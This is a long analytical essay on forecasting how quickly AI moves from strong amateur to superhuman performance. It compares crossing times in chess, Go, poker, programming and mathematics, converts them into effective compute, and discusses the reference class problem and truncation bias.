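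These projections rest on very little data. The study has scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, about six scores per test-taker. With so many gaps, different sets of abilities fit the data equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers. To get a consistent answer, the lab assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and committees at least as good as their members. It also assumed, unless the data showed otherwise, that each new model in a family improves on the last.

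The experts' lead over current AI depends heavily on the first assumption, that an expert can't be worse than a generalist. None of the domain experts in the data were tested on the abstract puzzles that define fluid intelligence, so the lab did not observe them outperforming current AI on those puzzles. A biologist might well be no better at them than anyone else with a degree.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people much lower on agentic work than the other six did, so that AI was about to overtake every human group. The same four placed people higher on fluid intelligence, so that the best models were still behind the average human. The two sets of placements fit the scores equally well, so the data can't distinguish between AI that has just become competent at agentic work and AI that is nearly superhuman at it.

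### Research mathematics in autumn 2026

About a year before October 2027, the lab's forecast date for top performers, AI produced results in research mathematics that the best humans had not managed. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

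On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

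Proving the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond the level of an olympiad medallist, since the best mathematicians had failed to do it for 167 years. It is less clear how much credit belongs to the AI alone. Alpöge guided the approach and said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The OpenAI manuscripts involved much less human direction, and their number is harder to attribute to luck. The success rate was only 9 per cent, but few mathematicians make progress on 372 research problems in a lifetime.

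The early arrival doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The lab based its top level in mathematics on one gold medallist's score on school competition problems. Its data did not show what the best research mathematicians can do, so its scale could not have predicted these results even if models had followed the trend exactly. The two events also give only a finishing date. Nobody recorded when AI became as good at research as a capable graduate student, so research mathematics has no crossing time to compare with the one for programming.

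### Test scores and professional work

A reader of the lab's first study objected that its claims could not be true, because average people, skilled generalists and domain experts all still have jobs. The lab agreed that a model that matches an expert's benchmark score can't necessarily replace the expert. Benchmarks leave out ambiguous instructions, dealings with other people and months of work on one project. But the lab replied that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and scored lower than the leading models. Both points are right, and the disagreement is mostly about what to call the groups.

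Some scores overstate ability even at the tasks they test. Models may have seen the questions during training, and Margondai and colleagues cite evidence of this for SWE-bench, a popular test of fixing software bugs. Companies also tend to grade their own products and sometimes choose weak human opponents. In one study of difficult medical cases, an AI system made the right diagnosis up to 85.5 per cent of the time and doctors only 20 per cent, but the doctors were generalists who could not use a search engine or ask a colleague. New contest problems with outside graders avoid most of these flaws, so there is good reason to trust the programming and IMO results more than the benchmark scale.

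People had an advantage on longer tasks until recently. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research problems from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. In another 2025 test, professionals compared AI and human versions of real work products from 44 occupations without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of cases, roughly triple the rate for models from the year before.

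None of this by itself makes the crossing times wrong. If AI always needed another two years to get from a good test score to professional competence, the start and the finish would both come two years later, and the crossing would take just as long. It would take longer only if the delay grew with the level of skill, which is plausible because the best professionals tend to do the longest and least well-defined work. In mathematics, though, any such delay at the top was short, since AI went from a perfect IMO score to the Riemann hypothesis in four months.

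Predicting real events is a useful check because the outcome shows who was right, and no model can have memorised it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared models with members of the public and with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

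In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081, after an adjustment for difficulty, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The public's median forecast had been better than any model's a year earlier, but many models had since overtaken it. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January 2028. On that projection, AI would take one to two years to go from the level of the general public to that of the best human forecasters. The crossing time would be shorter, because this period starts below strong amateur level.

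## Do the cases agree when measured the same way?

The precedents disagree partly because people measured them differently. The published figures for chess and language models differ by a factor of about twenty. Counting both from strong amateur level reduces this to a factor of about ten, with 27 years for chess and 2.6 years for competitive programming, the best-documented task for language models.

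| Case | Start | Finish | Crossing time (years) | Main driver | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | rating of 2000, 1979 | above the highest human rating, 2006 | 27 | hardware and software, about equally | good start, fair finish |
| Go | 5 dan amateur, 2011 | win over the top-ranked player, 2017 | 6 | neural networks, after late investment | good, but few games at the end |
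| Two-player limit poker | level of keen online players, 2003 | level of the best specialists, 2008 | 5 | better ways to compute an equilibrium | fair, with a start inferred years later |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 2015 or earlier | win over specialists, 2017 | at least 2 | the same | no usable start |
| Protein folding | expert teams in 2006 or Foldit players in 2010 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 10 to 14 | neural networks | precise scores, but no unaided human range |
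| Competitive programming | 85th percentile, December 2023 | AtCoder finals, July 2026 | 2.6 | reinforcement learning | good, but one event at the end |
| Olympiad mathematics | silver medal, 2024 | perfect score, 2026 | 2 | reinforcement learning | good, but starts too high |
| Technical benchmarks | skilled generalist, early 2024 | top performer, October 2027 | about 3½ | larger models and reinforcement learning | poor, and the finish is a forecast |

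Only chess, Go, limit poker and programming have evidence comparing AI with people at both the start and the finish, so they are the best cases for testing definitions. Evidence for the start is often missing because developers tested some programs only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out.

### Changing the finish

A crossing can end when AI wins one important match, when it is better over many games, or when nobody can find a way to beat it. These are the crossing times in years, all from strong amateur level:

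| Finish | Chess | Go | Limit poker | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One match or contest won | 18 | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Higher rating or equivalent | 27 | 6 | 5 | at least 2.6 |
| No known weakness | at least 27 | at least 13 | 12 | unknown |

Requiring a higher rating instead of one match win adds nine years to chess and little or nothing to the other games, and the order of the cases stays the same. Programming has no separate figure for this standard because OpenAI's system has won only one AtCoder final against top programmers, although it won by a wide margin.

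The strictest standard changes the results more. Limit poker takes 12 years instead of five, because the count ends in 2015 with Cepheus, a nearly perfect program. Go programs still have not met the standard. Nobody has searched for weaknesses in language models' programming in a way comparable to the search that found the ring attack in Go, so we cannot say whether language models were faster than Go programs by this measure.

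### Changing the start

The start depends on which people the AI has to match. The average adult doesn't play chess, so a program passes most adults as soon as it reaches beginner level. Active players are a harder comparison. Harder still is the level that an ordinary adult could reach after years of full-time training, which nobody has measured. Counting to a higher rating in chess and Go, and to the AtCoder finals in programming, gives these times in years:

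| People to match at the start | Chess | Go | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49 (beginner, 1957) | over 30 (beginner, by 1987) | over 4½ |
| Active players | 39 (rating of 1500, 1967) | about 20 (6 kyu, 1997) | about 4½ (AlphaCode) |
| Ordinary adults after full training | 27 (rating of 2000, 1979) | 6 or 7 (1 to 5 dan, 2010 or 2011) | 2.6 (85th percentile, 2023) |

The bottom row is guesswork, and so is treating 6 kyu as typical of active Go players. But the table shows that the choice of starting level matters most for Go. Its time to superhuman play is similar to that of chess when counted from beginner level, and to that of poker when counted from strong amateur level. On the dates that AI Impacts and Grace use, 49 years separate the first program from superhuman play in both chess (1957 to 2006) and Go (1968 to 2017). Chess programs spent 22 of those years below strong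 amateur level, and Go programs spent 43.

Go looks faster than any other case when the measurement starts even later, at the first win over a professional. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children, even with a heavy handicap, to beating the best players, but only six months to get there from their first win over a professional. Chess took nine years to cover the equivalent stage, from Deep Thought's win over a grandmaster in 1988 to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. So the last stage was quicker in Go than in chess, whether it is measured from amateur or professional level.

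The difference between chess and programming is the hardest to remove by changing how the times are measured. The shortest reasonable time for chess is 14 years, from master level in 1983 to the 1997 match. The longest time for programming with a known start is four and a half years, counted from AlphaCode, which performed close to an average contestant. Even with these figures, which bring the two cases as close together as possible, chess took about three times as long.

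One reason to prefer trained people as the comparison is that much of the human range reflects practice. For instance, the three years that AI Impacts gives for labelling photographs cover only the progress from the level of untrained people to that of trained people. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of an AI forecasting model, adds that skill in Go varies with motivation and experience as well as innate ability, and that only the best players can make a living from the game. The full range may therefore be much wider than the range that matters economically.

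### From years to effective compute

A crossing time depends on how far AI had to improve and on how fast its developers increased the resources behind it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) treats these separately, as a distance divided by a speed. The distance runs from AI that could take over 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could take over all of them, which differs from the gap between amateurs and champions. Davidson's best guess was that crossing it takes about four orders of magnitude more effective compute. If human investment alone raised effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, the transition would take eight years. AI that speeds up its own development would shorten this, and the model's median is about three years.

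Factors of ten are a convenient unit because skill tends to rise by a similar amount each time developers multiply computing power by the same factor. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports this pattern in chess, Go and protein folding. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess, 246 more in Go and 6.7 more points on the protein-folding score.

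For tasks without a shared rating, a forecaster can use Redwood Research's estimate of about 1.2 SD of human skill per factor of ten in effective compute. The same factor of ten also allows three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast, so a developer who cared only about skill should gain somewhat more than 1.2 SD. Redwood's essay is mostly about progress beyond the best humans, but nearly all of its evidence comes from within the human range.

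Exams provide the simplest evidence. The essay converts the exam percentiles of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4, into SDs and finds that GPT-4 was around 1 SD better. The gain was 0.5 SD on the SAT, a college entrance exam, 1.2 on the law school admission test, and 1.9 on a school calculus exam. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the overall gain was about 0.7 to 1 SD per factor of ten.

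The essay also finds steps of about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3, both on Codeforces and on AIME, a mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and the essay's guess for the earlier step is also about tenfold. OpenAI's own Codeforces percentiles for the three models (62nd, 89th and 99.8th) give steps of 0.9 and 1.65 SD, so the gain may have been larger than the essay's figure. The tenfold increases probably applied only to reinforcement learning, one part of the training. If so, total compute grew less than tenfold at each step, and the gain per tenfold increase in total compute was larger still.

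AlphaGo Zero improved much more steeply. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about 2400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4000, somewhat above the best. That is about 1.9 SD for less than three times the compute, or around 4 SD per factor of ten. The essay's final estimate is 2 to 4 SD per factor of ten, because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast and the final version of AlphaGo Zero needed a larger network and more training to reach the same ratings. The figure might be closer to 1 without search during play, according to the essay.

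Data on human brains also suggest a steep rate. An increase of about 12 per cent in brain volume is one SD, and is associated with a gain of about 0.3 SD in IQ. A tenfold increase is about 20 of these steps, so it would add about 6 SD. Redwood Research lowers this to as little as 2 SD after allowing for other differences between brains and AI training. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, an online discussion, estimates that the range from 3 SD below average IQ to 3 SD above it covers close to two factors of ten, or about 3 SD per factor. These comparisons extend a weak correlation far beyond any brain that has existed, so Redwood Research is right to give more weight to results from AI models.

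The time for a crossing is then

years = (finish − start) / (SD per factor of ten × factors of ten per year)

Suppose AI starts 2 SD above the median of a profession of two million people, at about rank 50,000, and has to reach 5 SD, the level of the best member. At 1.2 SD per factor of ten, covering those 3 SD takes 3/1.2 = 2.5 factors of ten. Redwood Research estimates recent growth at a factor of about 15 a year, or 1.2 factors of ten, so AI would take 2.5/1.2 = 2.1 years. At 0.5 SD per factor of ten, it would take five years.

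| SD per factor of ten | Factors of ten needed | Years at 1.2 a year | Years at 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |

The last column uses Davidson's average speed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that both compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, so the column for 1.2 a year fits recent history better. The times in that column still range from ten months to five years. Redwood Research's "huge error bars" are therefore wide enough to cover both the programming and the Go results.

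### Standard deviations or ranks?

Redwood Research also considers a *rank-order model*, in which each factor of ten improves AI's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20. An AI as good as the 1,000th-best software engineer would become as good as the 50th-best. The essay applies this model only to AI already in about the top quarter of the profession.

The two models predict the same progress at around 1.5 SD above the median, where a gain of 1.2 SD improves rank by a factor of about 20. Their predictions diverge higher up because good people become scarce so quickly. In a profession of two million, going from 2 to 3 SD improves rank by a factor of about 18, and going from 3 to 4 SD by about 43, so a steady gain in SDs means faster and faster progress through the ranks. In the worked example, going from rank 50,000 to rank 1 requires 3.6 factors of ten under the rank-order model,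 because 20 to the power of 3.6 is about 50,000. That takes three years instead of 2.1.

Redwood Research prefers standard deviations overall but suspects ranks are more accurate close to the best humans. Beyond the human range, ranks seem to predict too little improvement. Under the rank-order model, a Go program with 1,000 times the compute it needed to match the best human would be only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths. Redwood Research thinks a program built today with a large budget would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

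Competitive programming offers a rough test. OpenAI's o3 was at the 99.8th percentile on Codeforces and 175th in the world, which implies about 90,000 competitors. The 85th percentile, where the crossing started, is then about rank 13,000 and 1 SD above the median. The best of 90,000 is at about 4.2 SD. With effective compute growing by 1.2 factors of ten a year, the models predict these times:

| Stage | SD model | Rank-order model | Actual |
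|---|---|---|---|
| 85th percentile to best | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 175th to best | 11 months | 17 months | 19 months |

The rank-order model does better on both, and the last stage was not part of the evidence for either model. But the match is this close partly by luck. AtCoder holds its finals once a year, so an AI system might have been good enough some months earlier, and the number of competitors on Codeforces is only a proxy for the field that AtCoder's finalists come from.

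Another advantage of ranks is that they do not depend on how many unskilled people the comparison includes. Suppose the two million professionals in the worked example are better at their job than anyone else among five billion adults. Measured against all adults, the person at rank 50,000 is about 4.3 SD above the median and the best is about 6.2 SD above. The distance between them shrinks from 3 SD to about 2, and the predicted crossing from 2.1 years to about 1.4, although their ranks have not changed. Anyone who uses the SD model should therefore state the population and use the same one throughout, which is difficult here because Redwood Research's own evidence mixes exam-takers, contest programmers and Go players.

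The choice of unit also affects forecasts beyond the best humans. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the gap between those humans and the median professional. For a profession of two million, that means 10 SD above the best human, where no human data supports either model.

### Do inputs narrow the spread?

Chess and programming look much more alike when measured by inputs. Thompson and colleagues find that the computing power of chess programs grew by 38 per cent a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. In Go it took about three and a half years. A tenfold increase takes ten months at Redwood Research's figure for recent AI. Programs in the 1980s may have improved slowly mainly because their hardware improved slowly.

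A fair comparison must also count better software, because effective compute includes it. In chess, hardware growth of 38 per cent a year is 0.14 factors of ten a year. If hardware accounted for about half of the improvement, as Grace's survey of algorithms found, software added about as much again, for a total of 0.28 a year, or about 7½ factors of ten over 27 years. In programming, growth of 1.2 factors of ten a year over 2.6 years comes to about three. Chess took about ten times as many years as programming, but only about two and a half times as many factors of ten of effective compute.

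Ratings give a similar answer for chess. Grace's range of 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of speed is about 100 to 200 points per factor of ten, so the 902 points between strong amateur level and Rybka's rating would take 4½ to 9 factors of ten in speed. The calculation for programming is less certain because it applies the growth rate of AI in general to one skill. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning much faster than that rate in late 2024, so programming may have needed more than three factors of ten, which would bring it closer to chess.

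Go fits less well. If a 5 dan amateur is rated about 2400 on the scale that put Ke Jie at 3624, the gap is about 1,200 points. At Thompson and colleagues' rate, closing it takes about 100,000 times as much computing power. At the growth rate they found for Go, that increase should have taken 17 years, but programs closed the gap in six. However, most of AlphaGo's advantage came from training, and Thompson and colleagues count only the computing power that Go programs used to play.

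AlphaGo Zero shows how much the choice of measure matters. It gained about 1,600 points while its training compute grew less than threefold. That rate, some 3,700 points per factor of ten, is 15 times the rate for playing hardware. Crossing the human range in Go therefore took either less than one factor of ten in training compute or about five in playing hardware. The lower figure covers only the part of a training run that passed through the human range, and leaves out the years of research that made such a run possible.

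Protein folding has the same problem, with less data. The median score on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 to 87 in four years. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that should have taken seven such increases, or about 18 years at the estimated growth rate. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers from the CASP contests and could extract computing figures for only five systems. Their estimate of 145 per cent yearly growth in computing power has a margin of error so large that the data are consistent with no growth.

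Their study omits poker and has no consistent record of how much computing chess and Go programmers used to develop and tune their programs. It also treats the amount of labour as roughly constant, which is doubtful for Go because large companies joined in at the end. The benchmark scale for language models cannot fill the gap, because Ho and colleagues deliberately built it without assuming any relationship between a model's training compute and its score. This makes the scale easier to apply, but distances on it cannot be read as factors of ten in compute.

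Progress on that scale has not been steady either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, with the change coming at about the time reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of the programming crossing falls in this faster period, so its length of 2.6 years may reflect the faster progress as much as the distance from a good amateur to the best programmer.

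## Which precedents belong in the reference class?

A forecaster who counts only language models would expect general AI to take two or three years to go from competent to superhuman. One who counts only chess and Go would expect between six and 27 years, and one who counts every well-measured case would get a median of five and a half years. All three could say they were taking the outside view and agree about how long each transition took, while disagreeing only about which cases are relevant.

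### One case, many classes

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the *reference class problem*. The Victorian logician John Venn explained it by imagining someone estimating the chance that a man named John Smith will survive the year. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India do, and only 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups and to countless others, because every fact about him puts him in another class.

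Sometimes a case belongs to two classes that support opposite conclusions. Venn supposed that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Those figures don't show whether an English person with tuberculosis should go there. Venn thought most people would decide by the state of the lungs, which probably affects health more than birthplace does, but that judgment relies on medical knowledge that the statistics don't contain.

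General AI is in a similar position. It will probably be a well-funded neural network, like the language models that reached the top in programming in 2.6 years. It will also have to do work that a computer can't easily mark, such as diagnosing eye disease, where programs took up to 20 years to match specialists.

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrow class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members, so at some point the statistics become too thin to use. The rule suits a life insurer with records of thousands of deaths. For general AI, the narrowest class is empty, because no general AI has yet gone from competent to superhuman. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, point out that the same thing happens to an insurer who insists on past customers identical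 to the new one in every way. The insurer can relax the requirement and still have plenty of data, but a forecaster of AI can't:

| Class | Well-measured cases | Crossing times (years) |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | none | none |
| Language models | programming | 2.6 |
| Neural networks | Go, programming | 2.6 and 6 |
| All AI | chess, Go, limit poker, programming | 2.6, 5, 6 and 27 |

Even the widest class has only four members, which is too few for reliable statistics of the kind Reichenbach had in mind.

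When two overlapping classes disagree, Reichenbach's advice was to gather data about the overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that an estimate is often possible without such data. If a fraction *r*₁ of one class and *r*₂ of the other have some property, Thorn's estimate for a member of both is

p = r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

The formula comes from pairing members of the two classes and keeping only the pairs in which both have the property or neither does. Suppose AI crossed the human range within five years at 80 per cent of the tasks where it used neural networks, but at only 30 per cent of the tasks without automatic scoring. For a task where AI uses neural networks and there is no automatic scoring, the formula gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63 per cent.

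The formula wrongly treats every rate above one half as new evidence. In one of Thorn's examples, Robert lives on the third floor of an apartment building and may own a car. If 60 per cent of the building's residents own cars, and the rate is the same on his floor and on his side of the building, then knowing his floor and side adds nothing. The formula would still raise the estimate to 69 per cent. For AI, the two rates would also come from a handful of cases, some of them in both classes.

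The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that redefining probability doesn't remove the problem either. People who define probability as a frequency have to choose a class. Those who define it by equally possible outcomes must choose how to divide up the outcomes, and those who define it as the tendency of a physical set-up must choose which features belong to the set-up. People who treat probability as personal confidence can avoid such choices only by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, and then the probabilities offer no guidance. So a forecaster who is "70 per cent confident" of a short crossing still has to explain which past cases support that figure.

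*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that people construct probabilities by building models, so there is no single true probability for the right reference class to reveal, and therefore no problem to solve. This reasonably answers the philosophical question, but a legislator who wants to know whether the gap will be two years or twenty still needs someone to choose a model.

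Roth and Tolbert offer more practical help, at least for people who make many predictions. If two hospital models give different predictions for many patients, those patients' outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong and how to improve it. General AI will arrive only once, so this method can't settle the forecast directly. But a forecaster who relies on chess and one who relies on language models should also disagree about dozens of narrower tasks at which AI has recently become competent. The outcomes would show whose reference class predicts new tasks better, though general AI might still differ from all of these tasks.

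### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls many arguments of this kind *reference class tennis*. Each player has a favourite class, whose members resemble one another more than any of them resembles general AI, and uses it to end the discussion by saying that things always turn out that way. He was criticising Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, who had argued that advanced AI would probably give people advice, as Google Maps does, instead of acting by itself. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps and the review site Yelp have far more in common with each other than either has with advanced AI.

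Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed dropping the term "outside view". It originally meant reference class forecasting, but he found people using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He didn't object to using any of these methods where appropriate, but he thought the good record of reference class forecasting gave the others undeserved credibility.

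The terms had become so loose that Kokotajlo could list Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive as an example of both an inside view and an outside view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the estimate as an inside view because it relies on an explicit model of computation. The paper contrasts it with Davidson's 2021 forecast, which uses reference classes and which Kokotajlo also accepts as a proper example of an outside view.

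Yudkowsky doubted that a change of vocabulary would help, because people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". He suggested that an argument is only an analogy if the new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from one another. In his view, the experiments that support the outside view all involved much closer matches, such as predicting how late someone will be with this year's Christmas presents from how late they were in previous years.

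A forecast of crossing times from board games fails Yudkowsky's test, because chess and Go programs resemble each other more than general AI resembles either. A class of chess engines, poker programs and language models comes closer to passing, because its members have little in common and general AI will at least resemble the language models. A forecaster can therefore do better on the test by adding unrelated cases, although this widens the range of past outcomes and makes the forecast vaguer. The test is good at exposing a narrow class that doesn't fit, but it can't show that a broad class is informative.

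Others defended reference classes. One reply to Yudkowsky was that the Christmas example differs from AI only in degree, because someone still has to judge that this year resembles earlier ones and decide whether to count the last ten years or a whole adult life. Another reply objected to the word "the" in "the outside view". People who talk about *an* outside view admit that there are others, and the writer thought that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to past cases. A participant in the older argument noted that refusing every reference class is also a way to win the argument, since it lets a person ignore all evidence about how similar things turned out.

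These replies show that reference classes are worth using, but not how to choose one. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster, argues that the choice always depends on a model of the world. To predict whether Kim Jong Un will survive, one could look at North Korean men of his age, at his family, or at dictators. The best class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. For AI, the essay suggests that the economist Robin Hanson would probably choose supposedly revolutionary technologies that have not yet attracted much investment. AI no longer fits that class, because companies have since spent enormous sums on it.

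The essay recommends consulting several models. One reader, disappointed that this left the problem unsolved, offered $100 to anyone who could solve it by the end of the following year. Another wanted a way to set weights, and the essay's author replied that a better causal model usually helps more than a better reference class. Someone who understands that share prices move almost at random will look up how much they vary, without worrying much about which past prices to compare. For AI, the equivalent is comparing effective compute instead of years, which brings chess and programming much closer together.

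### Which cases get onto the list

The precedents are not a random sample of the tasks at which AI has improved, because researchers often picked games for convenience. In Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the development of the draughts program Chinook, says he always worked with games because their rules are easy and they are fun. Four of the five tasks listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* are games.

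This could bias the crossing times in either direction. A program can play millions of practice games and get each result immediately, which should make progress faster than in most kinds of work. But games have little commercial value, so small teams worked on them for decades, which should have slowed progress. The first effect probably matters more for recent systems, which learn from automatic feedback and are backed by large companies.

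Tasks that are hard to score tend to be left out of the reference class entirely. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to place programs on a human scale, but the plan changed, partly because people and programs sometimes differed in kind rather than degree. A task where they differ in kind has no crossing time, so it can't serve as a precedent, however important it is.

People also remember finished crossings of the human range better than unfinished ones, and sometimes confuse the two. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) concludes that AI had reached a high professional level, but its table labels the same period "beginner to superhuman". The program, DeepMind's AlphaStar, later played anonymous opponents on the game's European servers. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it came within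 the top 0.15 per cent of 90,000 players. Up to about 135 players may have been at its level or above, so StarCraft was still an unfinished case in 2019.

Several precedents also share an origin. DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaFold and AlphaStar within a few years of one another, all with deep neural networks. The systems learned from different kinds of data, but all three benefited from the same staff, budget and general advance in neural networks. The precedents from language models are even more closely connected. Results in programming, olympiad mathematics and technical benchmarks all improved when companies began to build reasoning models, so short crossing times in these three areas may be little more than one observation.

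If every pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, then *n* cases contain about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three cases with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5, and three with a correlation of 0.9 are worth barely more than one. Nobody can measure ρ with so few cases, but zero is clearly too low.

### Recent crossings have to be short

A list of completed crossings would also make recent ones look short even if AI were no faster than before. If AI reached strong amateur level at a task in 2022, that crossing can be on the list by 2026 only if it took four years or less. Slower crossings that began that year are still unfinished, so they are missing from the list. Statisticians call this *truncation*.

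Suppose that AI reaches strong amateur level at ten tasks every year, and that the ten always take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 years to finish. The true average is 11 years and never changes. Someone who looked only at the finished cases in 2026 would nevertheless see a dramatic acceleration:

| Year AI reached strong amateur level | Tasks finished by 2026 | Average time among finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
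| 2002 | 10 of 10 | 11 years |
| 2010 | 8 of 10 | 9 years |
| 2016 | 5 of 10 | 6 years |
| 2020 | 3 of 10 | 4 years |
| 2022 | 2 of 10 | 3 years |
| 2024 | 1 of 10 | 2 years |

The real list has the same pattern. The crossing in programming began in December 2023, so it could have taken at most three years by December 2026, and it took 2.6. The crossing in Olympiad mathematics began with a silver medal in 2024 and took two years. Chess would not have appeared on such a list until 27 years after its crossing began.

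Truncation hides slow crossings, but it can't produce fast ones. If every crossing still took at least five years, AI would not yet have finished any task that it started in 2023. Programming therefore proves that a crossing can take less than three years. To know whether that is typical, a forecaster would need to count all the other tasks at which AI reached strong amateur level at about the same time, and nobody has kept such a list. (Statistical methods can correct for unfinished cases, but only if someone has recorded them.)

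Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides separate evidence that progress has sped up. It avoids truncation because it measures how quickly scores rise, whether or not AI has reached the top. It uses four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. For each measure, it fits eight kinds of curve to the early data and checks how well each curve predicts later scores. It also repeats the analysis in a way that keeps frequent model releases from looking like faster progress.

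Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have recently trained their models. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would have been hard to detect.

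Recent crossings are therefore short partly because progress has sped up. But Epoch AI compares newer language models with older ones, not with chess or Go programs, so its figure can't show how much of the difference between the precedents comes from truncation. The three measures that sped up also mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and companies have tried hardest to improve. Epoch warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

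### Four more cases

Draughts, StarCraft, image classification and the diagnosis of eye disease usually get less attention than chess and Go. Adding them to the reference class is a simple way to test how much the usual selection affects the estimate.

For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures from beginner level in about 1956. A better starting point for competent play is 1962, when a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM won a game against Robert Nealey. IBM described Nealey as one of the country's foremost players, but he seems to have been closer to a strong amateur. He had made his name by beating local opponents and did not become champion of Connecticut until 1966. In 1994 Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. These dates give a crossing time of 32 years, though one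 game is weak evidence for the start, and AI Impacts found contradictions in the Wikipedia pages that supplied most of its dates.

Draughts also has a definite upper limit. In 2007 Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the opening position. Geller (2007), in *Checkmate for checkers*, summed up the result as an unbeatable program. By the strictest standard, that no opponent can find a weakness, programs took 45 years to go from competent to superhuman.

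StarCraft has no usable start date. Korzekwa's date for beginner level, 1998, comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and nobody recorded when programs became as good as strong amateurs. The 1998 date is also for the original game, whereas AlphaStar played its sequel. AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0 in December 2018, but in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) largely agrees with critics who said it won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person.

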